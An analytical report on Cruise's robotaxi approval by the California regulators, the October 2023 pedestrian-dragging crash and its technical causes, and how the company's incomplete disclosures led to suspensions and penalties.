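The companies' definitions left out much of what worried the fire department. A car that blocks a fire engine for three minutes and then drives off doesn't count among Cruise's 177 retrievals, because nobody had to retrieve it. Julia Friedlander, of the city's transport agency, told the commission that officials had recently reviewed a handful of incidents with the companies, which had not classified any of them as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition.

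Cruise's figures for emergency scenes were also unreliable. A keyword search of the 177 retrievals found two that involved first responders, while a broader search for trouble at emergency scenes found 17 cases. Staff had not had time to review all the data by hand. Cruise said its cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times in almost 2.1 million miles, or about once every 12 miles. Waymo put its own rate at once every 100 miles. Waymo's figure included quieter places than San Francisco, but the two companies were probably also counting different things.

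The two sides disagreed about the trend. The city's incident reports peaked in June 2023. Cruise said it had needed one retrieval every 11,500 miles over the year so far, but only one every 30,000 in June, and Waymo reported an 80% fall in its own rate. Both accounts can be true if a fleet grows faster than its software improves. The rate per mile shows whether the cars are getting better, but a fire chief has to plan for the total number of incidents. Cruise averaged about 10,500 miles a day in the first half of the year. At ten times that mileage and June's improved rate, its staff would have had to retrieve three or four cars a day, up from fewer than one.

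### Who had to prove what?

Before the fleets grew, San Francisco wanted the companies to show with public data that their cars could keep out of the way of emergency crews. The CPUC applied a much narrower test. Under its 2020 rules, a company needed a DMV permit and a complete and reasonable passenger safety plan covering eight topics, such as how passengers would identify the right car and reach the company's staff. The rules set no performance targets and didn't make approval depend on a company's past record.

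Cruise qualified because its application and safety plan were complete. Staff ruled that the city's objection was a comment, not a valid protest, because it rested on policy arguments and would have reopened the 2020 decision. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) approved Waymo on the same basis as Cruise.

Cruise also argued that the commission's remit was passenger safety, so blocked streets were largely outside it, and that no stopped car had harmed a passenger. The CPUC didn't accept this, and in its resolution it described passenger safety and public safety as inseparable. It formally found that unplanned stops and bad encounters with first responders create hazards for both passengers and the public. But it set no limit on these hazards because it considered the cars' technical ability to be the DMV's responsibility.

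The DMV's oversight offered little reassurance, because the agency knew about immobilised cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. Cruise suggested that the city could enforce traffic law. City officers could write parking tickets, but Friedlander explained that state law required them to give a citation for a moving violation to the person in the driver's seat, and these cars had no driver. Waymo replied that it had paid at least one citation for obstruction. Even so, no agency was responsible for deciding how many blocked streets were too many.

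The city had also argued that Cruise's cars were in injury collisions at a much higher rate than the national average for human drivers, based on four such collisions over an estimated 790,000 miles. The CPUC was right to reject this argument. The mileage was too small for a reliable comparison, the national average was a poor benchmark for a dense city, and a safety driver had been in the car in three of the four collisions.

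The commission was less demanding about evidence in Cruise's favor. Its resolution called Cruise's safety record good and said that no reported incident had caused bodily harm. But the resolution's appendix describes a June 2022 collision involving a driverless Cruise car, after which people in both vehicles were treated for minor injuries. The statement about bodily harm may cover only trips under Cruise's permit for paid rides, for which the company had reported five collisions and no injuries, but that would make the record even shorter.

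The resolution dismissed the city's incident reports as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change the outcome. The reports were anecdotal, but the commission had in effect asked the city to prove a danger using data that only the companies held. Cruise had redacted its figures on stopped cars from a public federal filing, and the public versions of its quarterly reports to the CPUC were partly redacted too. Those quarterly reports didn't have to include unplanned stops in any case.

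Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma, who had run the hearing, cast the dissenting vote. She asked her colleagues to wait until 1 November so that the companies could explain the stops and how they would prevent more of them at emergency scenes. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog quotes her as saying that the absence of an injury or death so far "isn't the end of the inquiry".

Alice Reynolds, Darcie Houck and John Reynolds formed the majority, and a fifth commissioner was absent. In their resolution, they reasoned that Cruise had met the existing requirements and that any new ones belonged in a separate rule-making process, which would then bind Cruise too. They also cited the benefits that supporters expected, including easier travel for disabled people. The 39 supporters who had written in included organisations of blind people. John Reynolds criticised the opponents' analysis as anecdotal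 and argued that safety was a matter for the DMV. He had been a lawyer at Cruise until 2021, which drew complaints, but the legal bar on his voting had expired after a year.

### Was it worth waiting?

Both companies could already run driverless cars throughout the city at all hours, so a delay to November would have cost them fares but would not have taken any cars off the road. The usual argument against delay, that people keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime, was therefore weak here.

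It would also have produced useful evidence. At its average pace in early 2023, Cruise would have driven nearly 900,000 more miles by 1 November, far too few to learn much about injuries. But by Cruise's count, its cars would have encountered about 70,000 more emergency scenes, and field staff would have gone out to between 30 and 75 stuck cars. With an agreed definition and an outside check on the numbers, the commission could have learned whether the improvement both companies reported was real. It had begun work on new reporting rules in May.

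The commissioners could not see some of the important evidence. In November 2023 the news site The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents. One warned that the cars "may not exercise additional care around children", as quoted in InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*. In one test drive the software recognised a child-sized dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 miles per hour, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* adds that the cars reportedly struggled to detect large holes in the road. According to a safety memo described by The Intercept, Cruise had been running fewer cars by day to avoid children.

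Cruise denied that its cars failed to detect children or to take appropriate care around them. It conceded that in simulations that summer, the cars had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside. It said it had fixed the problem, which had appeared only in testing.

Competent safety teams write down their product's weaknesses, so the existence of such documents doesn't show that Cruise was reckless. But if the memo was as The Intercept described it, it was directly relevant to the vote, which allowed paid driverless rides during the day. None of the eight topics in the passenger safety plan required a company to disclose unresolved faults in its driving software, and the commission didn't ask about such faults separately.

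It would be unfair to judge the vote by the October crash, in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, because nobody on the commission could have predicted it. The commissioners did know that cars were obstructing emergency crews, that the companies' counts were unverified, and that one company hoped for a much larger fleet. Given that information, approving the applications was defensible under the CPUC's rules, but refusing to wait three months for a proper count was not a good decision.

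Waymo also passed the same test, and the IIHS has since found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in San Francisco. A review that mainly checks whether a plan is complete can't distinguish a company like Waymo from one like Cruise, which lost its permits within eleven weeks.

### The week after the vote

Within days of the vote, Cruise cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the car's passenger was injured (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). At the hearing, Cruise had stressed that none of the problems under discussion had harmed a passenger. The collision made it much harder to treat trouble with emergency vehicles as separate from passenger safety.

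San Francisco asked the CPUC to pause both approvals and reconsider them. The city attorney told KQED in late October that he had still received no reply.

The DMV acted faster, asking Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Based on the numbers the company gave at the hearing, that left about 150 cars at night and 50 by day. The cut roughly halved the number of encounters in which something could go wrong while the department investigated, though it didn't make any individual car safer.

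The California State Assembly explains that the DMV had to negotiate the reduction because it could not yet impose a restriction itself. Cruise's consent was only partly voluntary, since the DMV could have shut down its driverless service if the company had refused. The CPUC had written in its August resolution that it could modify an authorisation as well as suspend or revoke it. If that was right, California already had a formal way to limit Cruise's paid service, but that power belonged to the CPUC, which had just declined to set any limits.

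## Why did the Cruise car drag a pedestrian on 2 October 2023?

A car with a human driver hit the pedestrian first and threw her in front of the empty Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The Cruise car's software then got her location wrong, and the car drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise paid for Exponent's analysis and published it with large parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on Cruise's data, did not have time to evaluate all the relevant software, and did not cover Cruise's wider safety practices. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that the redactions hide even the number of cameras on the car.

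Koopman reconstructed the crash from the same documents, so his account reinterprets the evidence without adding to it. He advises readers to assume that the reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. However, the timings come from the car's logs and video, and some of Exponent's findings are damaging to its client, which makes those findings more credible.

### The crash by the second

At about 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car and a Nissan were side by side on Cyril Magnin Street, waiting at a red light to cross Market Street southbound. The Cruise car was in the lane nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

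The table counts seconds from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | What happened | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She comes off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
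| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of contact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Braking |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation triggers a fault response | Slowing |
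| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

### Could the car have avoided hitting her?

The Cruise car's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute and had correctly identified both her and the Nissan. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the software predicted for them were already consistent with a collision. But it used those predictions only to check whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other, so the car did not slow down for the crash about to happen in the next lane.

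Within a second of the Nissan hitting the woman, the Cruise car's software was recognising her only intermittently, and it last identified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. It still detected that something was in the road ahead, so it braked, but this slowed the car by only 0.5 mph before contact.

Exponent calculated that a brake request 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided hitting the woman, even allowing for the delay in the brakes. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly, but it took about half a second. Koopman concedes that a real system may need some time to react, but argues that even a slightly faster response would probably have reduced her injuries.

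The car had a much better chance to avoid hitting the pedestrian earlier, when the Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. To stop in time, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which left about 2.1 seconds to react to the first collision. Exponent assumes that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But by Exponent's figures, a driver who reacted in 2 seconds and braked as hard as the car could might just have stopped in time.

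A computer can react in much less than 2.1 seconds, but Exponent's summary suggests that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the braking calculation, unless "reacted" means something weaker than braking hard immediately.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up by 8 mph while the woman was still in its lane. The software correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before the car reached her. But California's vehicle code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more room when she came back into the lane.

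### Why the car drove off again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the car had hit, which side of the car was hit and how serious the impact seemed. A frontal collision with a person should have led to an emergency stop, with the car staying put afterward. The software treated a side collision as less severe and ordered an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road before stopping.

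The software used the positions it had tracked just before contact to work out where the impact had occurred. By then the woman was so close to the car that its body hid most of her from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. The sensors detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the collision as a side impact.

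When choosing its response to a collision, the software treated any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so failing to recognise the victim as a person did not cause this mistake. The software would have made the same choice if it had labelled her correctly but still misjudged her location.

The map also mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car had stopped in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to take it, but because of the map error the software rejected the location and drove on to find another. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed where it was even after misclassifying the impact.

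While the car was dragging the woman, its left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. One wheel lost traction as her body resisted the car's movement. The car finally stopped because of a mismatch in the rotation of its wheels, which the software handled as a loss of driving capability without detecting that a person was the cause. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise published alongside Exponent's, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

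The car contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but did not wait for an answer. Staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already dragging the pedestrian. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one staff member saw her "flung onto hood" and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Neither gave Quinn Emanuel an interview, and Fortune (2024) reports that its investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

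Better remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to watch a video and decide what to do.

### Stopping in the lane or pulling over

Cruise designed its cars to minimise safety risks "and other disruption" after a collision, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the filing for its later recall of 950 vehicles. In many cases that meant pulling out of traffic. This is sensible after a minor bump between two cars, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance.

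Cruise was also under pressure to stop blocking streets, and Koopman conjectures that it may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response. This is plausible, but the published parts of Exponent's report give no reason for the pull-over beyond reaching a minimal risk condition away from traffic. Cruise blacked out the passage on its criteria for where a car could pull over.

After a car hits a possible pedestrian on a street with a 25 mph limit, staying put is clearly the better choice, because moving may crush someone underneath the car. Stopping unnecessarily blocks a lane, usually for minutes. NHTSA reviewed cases of immobilised Cruise cars and found none that had led to a crash or an injury, although it thought the risk depended heavily on where the car stopped and whether its hazard lights made it easy to see. The decision would be harder on a freeway, where another driver could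 hit the stopped car at high speed.

The Cruise car had already stopped when it started moving again to reach a "minimal risk condition", and that movement added to the woman's injuries. The term makes it easy to overlook the danger of moving from one stopped position to another.

### Was the crash foreseeable?

When Cruise released the two reports, it said a hit-and-run driver had launched the woman into the path of its car, which "unavoidably struck her". Staff had earlier used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether anyone could expect a car to track a pedestrian through such a crash.

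Cruise had a point about the first collision, since the police found the Nissan's driver most at fault. Smith objects that the common description, "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", is unfairly incomplete because it leaves out the person who hit her and fled. It would be unreasonable to expect engineers to have planned for this exact sequence.

But they did not need to predict the exact sequence. Koopman points out that the woman might have seen the Nissan coming and run back across the Cruise car's lane. A car that slowed down for a pedestrian stranded in traffic would have been better prepared both for that and for what actually happened. He argues that robotaxis will inevitably face dangers that other people create, and that an acceptably safe robotaxi has to respond reasonably to the vast majority of them.

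This argument is even stronger for the dragging. The Nissan's driver had no part in the decision to move off again, and many kinds of collision could leave a person under a car. Cruise's recall filing describes the fault more broadly than its public statements did, as one that could occur after the car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Someone who had tripped could be in that position with no other vehicle involved. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

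In late October Cruise estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise was planning for a much larger fleet. At ten times its average mileage in early 2023, such a collision would happen between once every three months and once every two and a half years.

The estimate is also less reassuring when compared with human driving. At the pessimistic end of Cruise's range, this one fault would cause 0.1 dangerous collisions per million miles. That is nearly half of Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, which is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles from all causes. Not all of the collisions would seriously injure someone, so the real share would be lower, but it was still a lot of risk to accept from a single defect.

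### What the car needed to know before moving

The car's software relied on its estimate of the woman's position just before impact, then moved the car without establishing where she had ended up. Cruise reported that its updated collision software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The update fixes that known sequence, but the same kind of error could arise whenever a car acts on information that a collision has made out of date.

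Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be underneath it. In practice, the software would have to keep a record of a person it had recently been tracking, even after the sensors stopped detecting them. If it could not locate that person again, the car would stay where it was and request help.

Waiting for remote staff helps only if they can see enough to tell whether the car can safely move. The first video clips that reached the remote staff in Arizona showed the impact but not the dragging, and a person under the car may be out of view of every camera. Sometimes the car would have to wait, blocking the lane for longer, until someone at the scene could look underneath. An automatic recovery routine needs evidence of where the car and the people around it are now. If that evidence is missing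 after a possible collision with a person, the safer default on a city street is to stay still.

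## What did Cruise tell regulators, and what did it leave out?

People working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging within seconds, and senior executives discussed it before 8 a.m. the next day. But when Cruise staff briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV that morning, none of them pointed out the dragging. They relied on a video to show it, but the video kept failing.

Most of the record of who knew what comes from Quinn Emanuel, the law firm hired to investigate Cruise's dealings with regulators. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, according to the report Cruise filed with the CPUC in January 2024. It interviewed no regulators. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith observes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those at General Motors.

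### How Cruise lost track of the dragging

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car while it was still dragging the woman. Later that night, another contractor took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene. He found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Staff normally posted such pictures to a workplace Slack channel, but he was told to bring his phone to a Cruise building, which he thought was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m.

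Koopman found no sign that the remote centre used a planned hand-off to pass on what its staff had seen. The incident team first classed the crash as a minor collision and took two hours to raise it to the highest severity. Cruise had a written playbook for major incidents, but at least one employee said colleagues had abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Nobody appears to have interviewed the remote contractors until 10 October.

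The crisis team was mostly concerned with the press. The fire department's first statement described a woman pinned under an autonomous vehicle and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second clip showing that the Nissan's human driver had hit her first, and executives spent much of the night deciding how to use it. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to approve every clip. At 12:16 a.m. staff drafted a line for reporters saying that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They didn't yet know this was wrong, because the clip ended before the car started moving again.

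A full 45-second video with views from nine cameras became available at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had uploaded all the car's other data.

By then Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had used the remote centre's data to work out what happened. At 3:45 a.m. he posted in the 77-member crisis channel that the car had stopped and then driven another one to two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath at the time, he replied that he believed so. The crisis team discussed the movement at 6 a.m., and the senior leaders discussed it at 6:45 a.m.

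Quinn Emanuel concluded that more than 100 employees had received this information before the day's briefings, though not all of them had necessarily taken it in. Prashanthi Raman, a vice-president for government affairs, appears on the attendance list for the 6 a.m. meeting, but she said she didn't know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he didn't know about it either when he went into the DMV briefing.

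At the 6:45 a.m. meeting, the leaders decided not to change the company's public statement. One participant explained that the leaders thought they would lose credibility if they edited it. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, and several outlets published this. The claim had been an honest mistake at midnight, but senior communications staff now knew it was false. They dropped it on 13 October, after a company lawyer objected.

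### The briefings on 3 October

Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash. It planned most of the briefings the same way. One of Wood's colleagues would summarise the crash, Wood would play the full video, and the team would wait for questions.

| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said | What Cruise sent that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | The full video, twice, over a poor connection | Nothing about the dragging | No video on record |
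| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Parts of the full video, which froze and went blank | Nothing about the dragging | The full video at 1:40 p.m.; a written report without the dragging at 2:37 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed: the full video with glitches (most Cruise attendees), or footage ending at the first stop (DMV) | Nothing about the dragging; possibly that the car sought a "minimal risk condition" | An email summary without the dragging; no video until 13 October |
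| CPUC, about 12:30 p.m., by phone | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Nothing about the dragging | No video until 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times, without faults | Confirmed the movement when officials asked | The police already had the 14-second clip |
| Press, through the afternoon | A slowed-down clip ending around the moment of impact | That the car stopped immediately | A public statement without the dragging |

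Before the meeting, NHTSA officials emailed Cruise to ask how the car had moved after the impact, and whether the software or the remote staff could tell that someone was trapped underneath. Cruise's team rehearsed for these questions, and notes from the rehearsal record deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick calling the movement the "biggest issue" and one that the company would need to explain.

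During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection interrupted the video. At least two participants recalled that he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and forgot to restart it. Nobody gave the prepared explanation, and afterwards staff marked it "[Not discussed]" in their notes.

Someone, probably Wood, also said that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but officials who hadn't seen the end of the video could easily have taken this to mean that the car had stayed still.

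Cruise staff described their approach as letting the video speak for itself. This was a poor way to disclose a serious injury, even when the video connection was good. Officials watching a distressing crash for the first time had to notice the dragging, which was visible in one of the nine camera views, and then know what to ask. Some DMV officials reportedly looked away in shock. Bleich was in the room with the DMV's director but didn't learn of the dragging, because he was watching the officials' reactions instead of the screen. At the mayor's office briefing, Raman saw the car in the video move again but didn't realise that it was dragging anyone.

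The afternoon meeting with city officials shows that the method could work. The officials asked Wood to replay the video, then asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. Cruise could have told the earlier audiences this in one sentence. Two of the four Cruise employees present were also seeing the full video for the first time, and one described the car's second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

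No senior leader gathered the teams that evening to compare what each audience had understood. The executives disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the crash. *Forbes* seems to have published the first public report of the dragging on 6 October, quoting a local politician.

### Three written reports to NHTSA

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, Cruise had to report the crash within a day and update the report after 10 and 30 days. In its instructions, NHTSA asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".

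A paralegal drafted the one-day report. He said he didn't know about the dragging, and his account ended with the car braking and hitting the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel put much of the blame on a lack of oversight by Cruise's lawyers. Koopman points out that this explanation is incomplete because Fenrick and the communications director both approved the draft. Fenrick had taken part in the discussion of the "biggest issue" that morning. The draft reached her at 11:30 a.m., just as the DMV briefing began, so she may have read it in a hurry.

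Cruise staff edited the wording to say that the pedestrian had passed "completely" through the car's lane, and changed "launching" to "deflecting" in the description of the Nissan's impact. The first edit helped to show that the car had no reason to brake for her. Nobody discussed whether to add what happened after the impact.

The ten-day report repeated the same account. Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed. He asked colleagues on Slack for updates, especially on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that he had no medical news, but the paralegal took it to mean that there were no updates of any kind. He checked the incident database, found no updates, and told NHTSA that there were none, although *Forbes* had reported the dragging several days earlier.

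Cruise finally described the dragging in its 30-day report in early November, after the DMV had suspended its permits. General Motors had pressed for the disclosure, and Bleich ordered it. One company lawyer had argued that the report didn't need to mention the dragging because Cruise was about to include it in a recall filing.

Some employees believed that the reports only had to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. The employee who had set up the reporting system disagreed, but was on holiday at the time. The phrase "post-crash details" very likely covers a car driving 20 feet with a person underneath it.

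Cruise also argued internally that NHTSA already had the full video. The video did reveal the dragging to NHTSA, as an official later told Cruise, but it didn't make Cruise's report accurate. The order required a written account, and anyone relying on the one Cruise gave would have misunderstood the crash. NHTSA also had to work out from the video what Cruise's engineers already knew. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office's announcement of a later criminal settlement, prosecutors acknowledged that Cruise had supplied the video the same day. They still described the report as inaccurate and incomplete, and noted that Cruise failed to correct it in the ten-day update.

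### Why the DMV suspended the permits

The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for the full nine-camera footage by that night. Cruise instead brought a nine-minute video with six camera views to a meeting on 13 October. The video left out the lower front cameras, which showed the impact and the later movement most clearly. According to Cruise staff, a DMV official objected that this was not the video the department had seen before and asked for the nine-camera view. Cruise uploaded the full video that day.

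The official's remark doesn't settle which video Wood played on 3 October, because Cruise's shorter clips also had nine views. A forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive too. Most of the Cruise attendees who remembered the video said it was the full version, but one agreed with the DMV that it wasn't.

On 16 October, California DMV and highway patrol officials told Cruise that it had misled them. Eight days later, the DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on four legal grounds, two for each permit.

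| Permit | Ground concerning the cars' safety | Ground concerning Cruise's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The cars' performance shows that they are not safe for public operation | The company misrepresented safety information about its technology |
| Driverless testing | Public safety requires immediate suspension | An act or omission by the company makes its testing an unreasonable risk to the public |

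According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) for the deployment permit, the second movement increased the risk of further injury and indicated that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. This conclusion from one crash was cautious but sensible, because the fleet shared the same software.

On misrepresentation, the California DMV said that the footage Cruise presented ended at the first stop, and that Cruise didn't disclose any later movement. It said this omission made it harder to judge the cars' safety promptly. Cruise kept its other cars on the road during those three weeks, so the DMV was overseeing a driverless fleet without an explanation of the fleet's most serious known fault.

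Vogt told the DMV's director that Cruise *had* shown the full video. In a public post the same day, the company wrote that it had proactively shared information with the DMV, CPUC and NHTSA, including the full video. This was misleading at best about the CPUC, which had asked for footage on 5 October and received it on the last day of the two-week deadline. Cruise's accompanying written answer described the car pulling out of its lane but omitted the dragging.

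If Cruise could have proved that the full video played to the end, it could have argued that it had concealed nothing. That would have weakened the misrepresentation ground but would not have answered the safety ground. The omission ground for suspending the testing permit was stronger, because nobody at Cruise claims to have told the DMV about the dragging.

Cruise had five days to request a hearing, but a request would not have lifted the suspension. To get its permits back, it had to explain what caused the crash, show that it had tested its fix, and account for not sharing complete data at the start. In January 2024 Cruise accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's conclusions, including that the DMV's complaint about non-disclosure was "not without justification".

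### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. The best argument for its finding is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it repeatedly for city officials. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have had little reason to show it to agencies that might pass it on, as one of them did. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff had chosen the full video so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

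However, soon after the DMV briefing, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that no regulator had really noticed that the car moved after rolling over the pedestrian, and she described this as a concern. Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a participant in the DMV meeting who felt lucky that officials didn't ask about the movement. One of them recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

Quinn Emanuel correctly replies that being relieved afterwards doesn't prove a plan to deceive beforehand, but this only covers the start of the meeting. Once staff realised that the regulators had missed the dragging, they were choosing to say nothing, whatever the original plan had been. By early afternoon, the engineers had presented senior leaders with a detailed analysis of the movement, but still nobody called the DMV.

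In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record, its written report, to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office largely agrees with Quinn Emanuel that Cruise tried to show the dragging during its NHTSA briefing but technical problems prevented it.

Quinn Emanuel's account of the written report conflicts with the charge Cruise admitted. The law firm attributed the report's omissions to lawyers who misunderstood the rules and supervised a paralegal badly, but the charge includes intent. Cruise had summarised the firm's finding on intent as applying to its "oral briefings on October 3", which would remove the conflict. However, the firm's own wording was broader and covered attempts to hide the details of the crash from regulators in general.

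Cruise's later admission about the report deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's review. Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies under investigation and described its review as unfinished. Prosecutors had the firm's findings, along with witnesses and some privileged documents that Cruise gave them. Still, no court tested the evidence, and a company may accept a charge to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. The charge also covers intent to *influence* an investigation, which is broader than intent to conceal a fact completely. That difference matters because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the report.

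The prosecutors' announcement doesn't name the employees whose intent was at issue, so most of the staff who briefed regulators may have acted in good faith while someone responsible for the report did not. Most likely, Cruise began the briefings without a plan to hide the dragging, and some of its staff then let the regulators' misunderstanding stand.

Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent is about regulators, and the case that Cruise acted in good faith is much weaker with the press. The senior leaders discussed the dragging, considered correcting the company's statement and decided against it. An employee wrote that morning that the leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

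### The three penalties

All three financial penalties were for what Cruise reported, and none was for the crash itself. They came to about $2.1 million.

| Authority | Payment | What it was for | What else Cruise had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUC | $112,500 | Incomplete information and misleading public comments | Report more data on collisions and minimal risk conditions |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Crash reports that left out the car's behaviour after the impact | Submit a plan to improve its reporting and meet NHTSA every quarter, for two years with an optional third |
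| Justice Department | $500,000 | A false record in a federal investigation | Run a safety compliance programme, cooperate with investigations and report every year, for three years |

In December 2023, the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. The following month, Cruise offered to pay $75,000 and report additional data. The final amount was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days that, by the CPUC's account, Cruise withheld information. The additional data were probably more useful to the CPUC than the money, since it had approved Cruise's expansion without a reliable count of stopped cars.

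Cruise agreed to NHTSA's *Consent Order* in September 2024 but, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith and had provided more detail in later reports. Less than two months later, it accepted the criminal charge, which is difficult to reconcile with that position.

The Justice Department settled with Cruise through a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors filed a charge but agreed not to pursue it unless Cruise broke the agreement during that time. They credited Cruise for publishing its internal investigation, sharing evidence and making witnesses available, and noted that the employees Cruise had identified as responsible no longer worked there.

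## What did the suspension do to Cruise and to public trust?

The California DMV's order of 24 October 2023 applied only in California, but two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere else, saying it needed to "rebuild public trust". Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, counted 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 across Austin, Houston and Phoenix. On those numbers, about a third of the fleet stopped without an order from any regulator. Less than 14 months later, General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business.

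### From the recall to the closure

Cruise fixed the software quickly. Its supervised test cars were already running a corrected version when it recalled 950 vehicles on 7 November. The recall covered software going back to October 2021, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to two years. Because Cruise and General Motors owned all the vehicles, there were no customers to notify. Cruise promised to install the fix on its driverless cars before they returned to service, but they never returned, so nobody learned how well the fix would have worked without a human in the car.

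On 16 October, eight days before the DMV acted, NHTSA had opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It closed the case in January 2025, partly because of the recall and partly because Cruise no longer had software on the road. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, three of which involved injuries, and the car had tried to avoid the person each time.

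Cruise took much longer to repair. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned on 19 November, and General Motors made its general counsel, Craig Glidden, one of Cruise's two co-presidents, according to a timeline from Sustainable Tech Partner. On 13 December Cruise dismissed nine executives, including its chief operating officer and the heads of legal and government affairs. The next day it cut about 900 jobs, or 24% of its staff, according to TTNews' *Cruise Lays Off 900, Multiple Executives as Fallout Worsens*.

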